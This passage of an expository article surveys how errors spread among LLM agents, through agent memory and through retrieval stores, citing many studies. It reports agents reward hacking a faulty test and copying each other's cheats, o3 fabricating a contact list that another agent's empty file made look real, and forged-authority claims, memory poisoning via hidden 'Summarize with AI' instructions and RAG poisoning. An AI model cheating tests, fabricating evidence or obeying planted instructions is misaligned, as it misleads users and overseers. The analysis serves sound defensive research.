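A spectral radius measures what happens when a claim can circulate through a loop, and it is zero in any network without one. A claim in a one-way chain can't return to an agent it has left, but it can still reach the end. If each handoff gets one chance and succeeds with probability 0.92, the claim reaches the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%. This is the formula pᵗ again, but here it gives the probability that the error survives. The growth threshold concerns errors that can return, so an error can travel the length of a chain without crossing it.

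Xie and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. Their fits start with all five agents at the same average level rather than with a claim at the first agent, so a good fit for the chain is weak evidence about how a claim travels from one end to the other. They report how far a system lies above the threshold only for stars and meshes. They also call the criterion a theoretical heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

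A sum over paths suits chains better. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how strongly a change in each agent's input altered its output, and put these strengths in a matrix W. The total effect of an error is then

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where Wᵏ collects the effects along paths of k handoffs and L is the length of the longest path. If a workflow has loops, they treat each round as a new set of agents. The sum always ends, because no path is longer than L, so the calculation needs no threshold. Its predictions of which conditions were most sensitive to errors had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the paths.

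### What did the agents in these networks pass on?

The fitted values have a more serious problem than the chain. The "error" in those runs was a random codeword with no meaning for the task, and an agent counted as infected once its output contained the codeword. So β measured how readily agents repeat a codeword. There was nothing false for them to correct, which may be why δ was close to zero.

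In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the agent's standing instructions, which makes it an infrastructure error, and the other agents had little means of checking it. In five of six popular agent frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did, even though some of the groups included a reviewer whose job was to check the work.

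A false claim sent as an ordinary message corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings. The exception was math problems in one framework, where the rate was 47%. When the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework but one. These were attacks, and an honest mistake does not usually carry a forged approval. Still, the results suggest that an error's chance of spreading depends heavily on how much authority the system gives the place where the error appears.

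How far a false claim spread also depended on where in the network it started. In one star-shaped framework, a claim that started at the hub, which all the other agents share, reached every agent, while one that started at a worker reached 9.7% of them.

Xie and colleagues also tested a defensive program that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares the claims with a record of confirmed ones and sends contradicted claims back for rewriting. Across its three settings, the program kept the final result clean in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about four and a half times as much text per usable result as self-review.

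In one star layout, the least resource-intensive setting of the defense reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that the claim reached fell from 80% to 18%. The difference βρ(A) − δ fell from 0.65 to 0.12, but because it stayed above zero, the claim was still growing by the paper's criterion, and the task ended before it could spread further. A group of agents that worked together for weeks might not get the same protection.

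### Errors that shrink on the way

Other experiments found that agents correct many of the errors they receive. Yu and colleagues inserted the same factual errors either into the input that the agents shared or into the input of a single agent. They tested three Qwen models and six ways of organizing the agents, including voting and debate, on questions that require facts from several documents.

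An error at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on how the agents were organized.

This is probably the most direct test of the difference between the two kinds of error, since only the error's reach changed, not its content. An agent that receives one wrong message can often check it against correct evidence from other sources. When the shared input is wrong, the other agents have read the same error, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. The size of the effect may differ in other models, and one arrangement with feedback between agents lost only 6 points to the shared error.

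Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors shrink even in a plain sequence. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. A score from 0 to 1 measured how far an answer's claims lacked support, and in the three-agent chains this score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

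Some of that drop comes from the design. In these runs GPT-5.3 always went first and a Llama model always went third. The averages reflect this order, with Llama's score over all its answers matching the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places. Llama had the best (lowest) score of the three models, so the score could have fallen even if no agent had corrected another.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered first, while chains that ended with it finished at 0.326 or 0.338. Reading the earlier answers seems to have helped, by a little more than half of the headline improvement.

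The researchers also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. It deleted most of the rest, sometimes along with correct material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In the growth model's terms, the agents removed errors faster than they copied them.

However, later agents may not correct an earlier error. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents repaired only a small fraction of the errors they received. A plan is harder to check than a fact about photosynthesis because every later step starts from the plan.

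The results are easier to reconcile when we consider where each error came from. Errors shrank when the next agent had independent knowledge or evidence to compare them with. They spread when they came with authority, when every agent read them, or when nobody could check them.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The largest experiment on copying between agents concerns cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The tests that checked their code included a faulty one, which rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent used a trick to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

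One of OpenAI's models cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected." Among the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%.

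These numbers show that a behavior can pass from agent to agent, but they are a poor estimate of how fast mistakes spread. The cheat solved a problem that no honest code could solve, so agents succeeded by copying it, but they usually gain nothing by copying a mistake. The networks also ran for too few rounds to show whether cheating would have leveled off. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The copying rate also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

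Some of the cheating that seemed to spread between agents had a common cause. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared file was still empty and nothing had passed between them. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. An observer who saw only the number of cheaters could easily have mistaken the effect of the shared instruction for contagion.

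Other agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had caught them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues switched off the part of their defense that blocks false claims but left the screening on, only 3.1% of the results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defense. The removal rate d in the growth model therefore includes only errors that other agents can no longer read.

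Shared files can also spread an ordinary fabrication. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together using a group chat and shared storage. In mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude Sonnet agent was asked to look up the list and created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of it. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list, and each agent lost more than eight hours of work. The group already included models from different companies, and all of them had access to the file.

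## What happens when an agent stores its own mistakes?

An agent with a memory can carry a mistake from one task to the next. Three studies since 2025 have tracked this over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Stored mistakes lowered the agents' performance in all three, and in one, the memory developed errors even though everything put into it was correct. None of the studies establishes that stored mistakes must multiply.

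### Write, retrieve, act, write again

Suppose the shop's support agent wrongly tells a customer that refunds come only as store credit. The harness records the question, the agent's actions and perhaps a mark for success or failure. Consolidation may later turn several such records into a lesson.

When another customer asks about a refund, the harness compares the new question with the stored ones and adds the closest few records or lessons to the context. It usually compares them by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. After the model acts, the harness writes a new record that depends partly on what it retrieved.

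A mistake may never affect a later answer, because the harness may not save it, the search may miss it, the model may ignore it, or a later update may overwrite it. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that measured some of these chances in an agent that remembers conversations containing images. The researchers planted errors in the agent's memory and traced them to its answers. When they distorted a stored value, the wrong value was still in memory at the end of the dialogue in 80% of cases. Answers failed 43 percentage points more often than in the control runs, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 10 points when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer, and 68 points when there was no other evidence.

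An entry that was correct when the agent wrote it can also do harm later. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 bad recommendations from the best agent in its tests, and 16 came from outdated memories the agent had not dropped. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still suggested a historical biography.

A stored mistake can reach a later task in two ways. The simpler one is reuse, in which the same entry enters the context again. The other is regeneration. The agent acts on a false rule, the record shows it acting that way, and a later consolidation draws a new false rule from the record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction." The chain is

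old rule → task done under the rule → record of that task → new rule.

Deleting the old rule stops the agent from reusing it but does not by itself stop the agent from generating it again, as with the shop's leftover transcripts. An agent that stores only raw records repeats its mistakes in fewer steps, because imitating a wrong record directly produces another wrong record.

### Agents imitate the records they retrieve

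In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that store raw records. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified types of attack in network traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

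Each agent started with 100 or 180 records built from training data and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four policies for what the agent added to its records: nothing, everything, what a language model judged to be good, or only results that matched the known answer closely enough. The last policy stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
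|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. All three did best when they stored only good results.

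Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience following. The more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. Close matches become more common as the memory fills up, so the agent increasingly imitates its records, which helps if they are right.

To measure the harm from stored errors, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved records but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent that used its own paths did worse from the start. The gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgment. Under the strict policy, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own paths overtook the one given correct paths, which surprised the researchers.

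The widening gap is the best sign in these studies that stored mistakes lead to more mistakes. But the gap could also widen even if the share of bad records stayed the same, because an agent with correct records has more to gain from imitation as matches get closer.

The health-records agent shows that a memory can be mostly wrong and still useful. Under the second-best policy, the agent kept a record whenever the model signaled that the task was finished. It answered about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly but added about 1,780 records, so more than 1,000 of those must have been wrong. It still did almost twice as well as with the fixed memory, perhaps because code that returns the wrong answer can show how to query the database.

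A small model helps explain why the storage policy matters so much. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task, as the driving agent did. It errs with probability a if that record is right and with a higher probability c if it is wrong. If w is the share of wrong records in memory, the agent's error rate is

e = a + (c − a)w.

When the agent stores everything, the share of wrong records moves toward the error rate itself. Setting w equal to e gives the level at which both settle:

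e = a / (1 − c + a).

With a = 10% and c = 60%, imitation doubles the original error rate to 20%, where it levels off. With c = 90%, meaning the agent copies nearly every bad record, the rate levels off at 50%, five times the original. The number of wrong records keeps rising because the agent deletes nothing, but the chance of an error on the next task depends on their share of all records, which levels off.

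If a reviewer rejects a fraction f of the wrong records before the agent stores them, the share of wrong records moves toward e(1 − f)/(1 − ef). When the reviewer catches 80% of them, the error rate in the worse example settles at about 12% instead of 50%. Each rejection also prevents the errors that the agent would have made by imitating that record. The numbers are invented, but they show how an imperfect check before storage can greatly reduce errors.

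### Correct records can produce false lessons

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that consist of lessons. Its main experiments used only successful runs or correct solutions, so any damage had to come from the consolidation.

The memory's usefulness typically rose at first and then fell. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and declined through the hundredth. In WebShop, the online-shopping test, a method that turns successful runs into step-by-step workflows scored 0.64 after 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same as an agent with no memory.

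One of the paper's experiments used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a model sees pairs of colored grids and writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then had it build a memory from correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it rewrote the memory after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% after ten rounds. The paper's abstract mistakenly says GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the problems, which is about the share it still solved.

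One-pass consolidation scored lower when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, averaging 70.0% against 55.8% for the step-by-step version. Its lead shrank from 47 points to 14, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

The starting point of 100% is doubtful too, because a model often fails a puzzle it has solved once. In a larger test, the researchers used all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, and it averaged 58.5% on them. If these include the original 19, as the description suggests, it averaged at most about 65% on those 19, and one-pass consolidation may have done no harm. On the 33 puzzles, the average fell to 55.1% after one round of step-by-step consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This loss of 20 points is a fairer estimate than the headline loss of about 47 points.

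In the same test, GPT-5.4 without memory solved each of the 33 puzzles in some of its runs, which the selection guaranteed. After one round of consolidation, its average had hardly changed, but it failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had replaced errors that varied between runs with errors that recurred in every run, so trying again no longer helped, as with the refund rule.

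### Do better models avoid the decline?

Zhang and colleagues also used OpenCode, a general coding agent, to give four newer models full control of their memory. The models could inspect, revise or delete anything in it. The researchers tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 updates.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
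| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its no-memory level, two models ended ten points below theirs, and one ended where it began. The caption to these results is therefore wrong that every model ended at or below its no-memory level.

The drop from the best score probably exaggerates the decline. One puzzle is worth two points, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so even a memory that never changed would seem to decline from its peak. Comparing scores with and without memory avoids this problem, and by that standard 400 updates of experience helped one model in four.

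The pattern appeared in all seven published memory systems that the researchers tested. Each declined from its peak in at least one setting, though some hardly declined with Claude Sonnet 5. Context length does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt with other puzzles until it reached about 790,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read) lowered performance by less than four points.

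### How a lesson goes wrong

In one run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping it would use them to remove bad lessons. Instead, it drew new lessons from the failures. Two of the five lessons at the end described a rule for tidying letter-like shapes by shifting their strokes, but no puzzle in the run had such a rule. The researchers traced it to a line of code that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model had repeated this mistake in its failed programs and then treated it as a pattern in the puzzles.

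Other lessons were true but came to be applied too broadly. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, which were of six types, one memory held a single lesson about objects inside a frame. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color. Its program passed all ten tests without the memory, but when GPT-5.4 had the memory, the program looked for a frame, deleted nearly everything and passed none.

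A single entry can cause much of the harm. One memory used for shopping tasks contained eight workflows, all drawn from successful purchases. The last was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no criteria for what was suitable. Removing that workflow raised the number of successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini. Both models also went through less than half as many pages. These were single runs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

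Scores attached to entries can also mislead. In a system called ExpeL, a rule gains a vote whenever the model endorses or edits it. The top rule in one run had 99 votes after 200 updates. By then the model had rewritten it to express at least three different ideas in turn, the last being the empty advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal. The system never reset the count, so most of the votes were for earlier versions of the rule.

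To see which part of the updating does the damage, Zhang and colleagues removed its features one at a time. These are GPT-5.4's scores after 400 updates, one per puzzle:

| How the memory changes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| The model rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| It only adds lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes lessons, but edits none | 64.0% |
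| It only adds lessons, and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

In the table, forbidding rewrites raised the score by about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. Zhang and colleagues single out rewriting as the most damaging step, but the results support at least as well the reading that return, the property that lets an error compound, does more damage. The 20-point gain is direct evidence of return because the only change was whether earlier lessons could influence later ones. However, the effect depends on how often the memory changes. When the model updated it once per eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons made the scores slightly worse.

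### Does deleting a lesson remove its effects?

Wang and colleagues tested a way to break the cycle. Their agent keeps the raw records of its tasks but stores no lessons. When a new task arrives, it may use the records to write guidance for that task, and it discards the guidance afterward. They compared this design, called Anti-Persistence, with three that keep everything they store. They tested three open models in three simulated settings (household chores, online shopping and school science), with ten rounds of practice before each final test.

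The agents that discarded their guidance succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that kept raw records and reused them directly succeeded on 53.5%, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept lessons and 49.3% for agents that kept both. Adding lessons to the records lowered the average success rate, although the best design varied between settings.

That comparison slightly favors the new design, because the design also chooses among four ways of using its records and learns which works best. A second experiment isolates the effect of storage better, because the agents in both versions wrote guidance and used it for the current task, and the versions differed only in whether the agents then kept it.

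| Model and setting | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases, by 3 to 28 points. On chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 29.3% of the time with no memory, so keeping the guidance erased the agent's entire gain from experience. The harm was smaller for the stronger model. The experiment shows that keeping guidance hurts, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from regeneration, because reusing bad guidance could produce the same result.

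On regeneration, Wang and colleagues offer a formal argument. They define the descendants of a lesson as all later lessons drawn from records that the agent made with that lesson in its context, including descendants of descendants. Let D be the set of descendants in memory, and suppose someone deletes a set of lessons R. The descendants that remain are

D \ R,

meaning everything in D that is not also in R. If R contains only the original lesson, all its descendants survive, and so do the records they came from. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment was needed to establish it. It also leaves open whether a given descendant contains the original mistake. But it does mean that an operator who deletes a false rule has to look for its descendants too, which requires provenance, a record of what came from what.

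The researchers then split regeneration into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that a new lesson draws on records made under a bad lesson, α the chance that the new lesson is then bad as well, and η the chance that the memory accepts it. The chance that one consolidation stores a bad lesson with a bad ancestor is

q × α × η.

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50%, their product is 10%. A system can lower any of the three, and if one is zero, errors can't compound this way.

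This product is different from the copying rate in the growth model. Determining whether bad lessons multiply requires knowing how many bad descendants each one leaves before somebody removes it. Wang and colleagues state that α is neither a count of offspring nor a growth factor, and that their analysis does not show that long-run decline is inevitable. None of the three studies determines whether a real memory is above or below the growth threshold.

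They have some data on whether bad lessons descend from other bad lessons. They labeled a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a bad ancestor were bad more often than lessons without one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores.

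This is what regeneration would look like, but it is weak evidence. A lesson about hard tasks will look bad because the tasks are hard, and lessons descended from it will probably concern hard tasks too. The appendix gives no group sizes, and the researchers note that they did not recompute the figures or check them against the original logs. They present the result only as an association.

### The case for keeping a memory

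Agents can still do better with persistent memory than without it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, agents with no memory succeeded on about 41% of tasks, and even the worst persistent design averaged eight points higher. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps with different sets of prepared rules. It succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with false ones. The false rules reduced its successes by only about one task, far fewer than the correct rules added. An agent that can see the result of each action may notice when a rule doesn't work.

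Raw records worked particularly well. In the puzzle experiments, they raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 38.6% to 76.6%, and the benefit did not fade over 400 steps. On household chores, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 52% of the time with no memory and 91% with short logs of individual past tasks. Three methods that merged those logs into lessons reached 57% to 75%. Lessons worked better than raw records in a few cases, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the app tasks.

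This seems to conflict with what Xiong and colleagues found, which is that agents get worse when they store all their raw records. The difference is that the records in these comparisons came mostly from correct solutions or successful runs, while Xiong's agents also stored their failures and later imitated them. Raw records preserve the evidence, but using them well still requires knowing which runs succeeded. Wang's agents stored the outcome with each record, so they could use a failure as a warning.

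Raw records also accumulate, and an agent that works for years can't read its whole history before each task. Zhang and colleagues accept that it will eventually need lessons, but they recommend writing lessons less often and keeping the records they came from. The agent can then check a lesson against those records and rewrite it, whereas an agent that has deleted the records may be left with only a false lesson.

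Checking lessons before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, a lesson-based shopping agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the same screened lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson can pass review and still be wrong for the task.

### Planted memories

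An attacker can exploit the same cycle by planting text for the agent to store. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them while that text is in its context. In memory poisoning, the agent also saves the instructions, so they outlast the session and can affect unrelated tasks.

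OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Cisco, the networking company, found that a routine developer workflow could leave a lasting injected instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They named the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

The first large collection of cases outside the laboratory comes from advertising. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes companies that put hidden instructions behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A visitor who clicks expects a summary, but the link also contains a request that the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

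Those figures count attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. Still, a user would have trouble noticing a saved instruction, because a biased recommendation looks like any other.

A planted note also differs from the refund rule in its reach. A personal assistant's memory usually serves one person, so each note affects only that person's later conversations. But one button can plant the same note in the memory of everyone who clicks it. Taking down the button prevents new cases, but someone still has to remove the existing notes from each memory separately.

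## How do bad documents in a retrieval store spread errors?

An agent writes its own memory, but the documents it retrieves, such as a shop's policies or web pages, are usually written by other people. All users of a service search the same store, so one bad document can mislead far more people than a note in one person's assistant. The damage is easy to miss because the document affects only users whose questions retrieve it.

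### How a document gets into an answer

Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, describe the usual version. The system first splits each document into passages, because models can take in only so much text at once. As in the search of an agent's memory, the system then compares texts by their lists of numbers. An embedding model produces these lists, called embeddings, for the passages and for each question that arrives. A common score for how close two embeddings are is the cosine similarity,

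sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores. In many systems a slower model, the reranker, then compares each of these with the question and reorders them. The harness pastes the top results into the context, and the model answers.

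The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and adds a new page without deleting the old one. The pages differ in a single number, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and a question about returns will match both.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval from a store of current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. A plain keyword search put a current document in its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the researchers made the search favor recent documents, outdated ones appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones also fell to 70%. Versions of the same article are unusually alike, so current and outdated documents may be easier to tell apart on the web as a whole, but a company's old and new policies are probably just as alike.

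A store can also cause errors when every document in it is correct. Splitting a document into passages may separate a rule from its exception. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a comparison by Gomez-Cabello and colleagues on a clinical task. Raters judged 50% of the answers at least somewhat accurate when the system cut documents at fixed lengths, and 87% when it adapted the cuts to the content.

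Another fault comes from upgrading the embedding model. Two versions of a model can place the same text in different positions, so a question embedded with the new version may be far from the right passage embedded with the old one. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that a minor training update to one model greatly reduced the overlap between the two versions' top ten results. In another model family, where the architecture had changed, the top ten results did not overlap at all.

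When the embedding model changes, the safe course is to re-embed every document, which is slow and expensive for a large store. *PoTAS* (2026) deals with the transition, when the store holds old and new embeddings whose scores are not directly comparable. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) instead converts the embeddings of new questions to match the old model's, which recovered 95% to 99% of the performance of a full re-embedding. Without a measure like these, the fault can go unnoticed, because a similarity search returns its best matches even when they are poor.

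### Few questions, but nearly every time

A mismatched embedding can spoil searches on any subject. A single bad document affects only the questions that retrieve it. The number of wrong answers it causes per day is roughly

n × h × f,

where n is the number of questions on its subject, h is the share of those for which the search brings it up, and f is the share of those in which the model follows it.

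Suppose the shop's agent answers 1,000 questions a day and normally gets 3% of them wrong. Ten of the questions are about the returns period. The search brings up the old page for 90% of these, and the model follows it 80% of the time. That makes 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 wrong answers a day.

| | Before the policy changed | With the old page still in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a day, all questions | 30 | 37 |
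| Accuracy, all questions | 97% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, returns period | 97% | 27% |

As with the refund rule, the overall accuracy looks normal. If errors are independent, the daily count of 30 wrong answers has a standard deviation of about 5, so seven more could be due to chance. Testing may also miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing none about the returns period. After a month, the old page has produced about 210 extra wrong answers, all to customers asking about the returns period.

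### How few documents does it take?

A large store offers little protection against bad documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts per question among 2.68 million ordinary ones, and the system gave the planted answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The model reads only the top few passages, so a planted text only has to outrank other passages on the same subject.

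That experiment used a simpler pipeline than many working systems do. Nie and colleagues found that earlier attacks, including the one tested there, lost much of their effect once the system split the documents and reranked the passages. They also developed an attack that remained much more effective after both steps, so these steps are a weak defense against someone who plans for them.

Documents written in good faith can do the same damage when they go out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. When given a document with the old guidance, Llama models switched to a wrong answer on 30% of the questions they had answered correctly without it, and Qwen models on 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.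 In a stress test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

Two shared parts, the system prompt and the retrieval store, can combine to spread errors. A prompt instruction to rely on the retrieved text is harmless while the store is accurate, but it raises f for every bad document in the store at once.

Those models had no current document to compare with the old one. Ouyang and colleagues gave models both, dated each passage, and told the models to prefer the newest information. With one current and two irrelevant passages, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions perfectly. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 81% perfectly, and its rate of harmful (wrong or misleading) answers rose from 4% to 14%. The share of perfect answers fell by about 23 points for each of two smaller models. Adding more irrelevant passages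 hardly affected the large model, so the outdated passage did harm because it contained a plausible answer.

The order of the passages mattered too. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B did better when the current passage came first (90% against 75%), while Qwen 2.5 7B did better when it came last (70% against 42%). A team that switched models but kept the same passage order could therefore lose accuracy even if its documents stayed the same.

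A search agent has more chances to catch a false document because it can keep looking. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small invented internets with 15,476 articles in all and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. *DRNOISE* (2026) used 100 research tasks, such as finding which supplier had both a valid certificate and a clean delivery record. The agent could work out the answer from either of two sets of records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking report that named the wrong supplier.

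| Model | Test | Accuracy without the false document | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shah and Ozgur | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | Shah and Ozgur | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | *DRNOISE* | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 88.7% | 1.0% |

All the true evidence was still available. In *DRNOISE*, agents often retrieved true records but accepted the false report without properly checking it against them. In the invented internets, agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and even those that searched at length often failed to combine the evidence. GPT-5 made 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, and models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the group was small and worked in only one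 of the four worlds.

These tests are deliberately harsh. Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first, which sets h to 100%. In *DRNOISE*, the false report was the only document that stated an answer outright, whereas a real store would often also contain a page that states the true one. The size of the loss also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in the main setup and 48 in another research framework. Still, better models alone may not solve the problem. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5, found that newer models were better at judging whether a claim is true but no better at taking the reliability of its source into account.

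### AI-written text in search indexes

The documents discussed so far came from outside the system, but a model can also retrieve its own answers after people publish them. Its outputs then become its inputs, the property called return.

A ranking bias could speed this up. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect they named source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect in four retrievers but disputed that it is inherent. All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and matching passages. In retrievers not yet trained this way, the preference varied with the retriever and the subject.

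Before training on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever ranked a relevant human text first in 27.7% of searches on a set of scientific claims and a relevant AI text first in 22.7%. After training, the order reversed, with human text first in 24.0% of searches and AI text first in 31.0%. The likely reason, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), is that surface features of the passages labeled relevant also happen to be common in AI text. If so, the bias would be a fault in one shared part, and a developer could remove it by training the retriever differently.

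Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated AI-written articles crowding out human sources. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten web pages and added twenty AI-written articles, one at a time. By the end, the AI articles made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 70% throughout.

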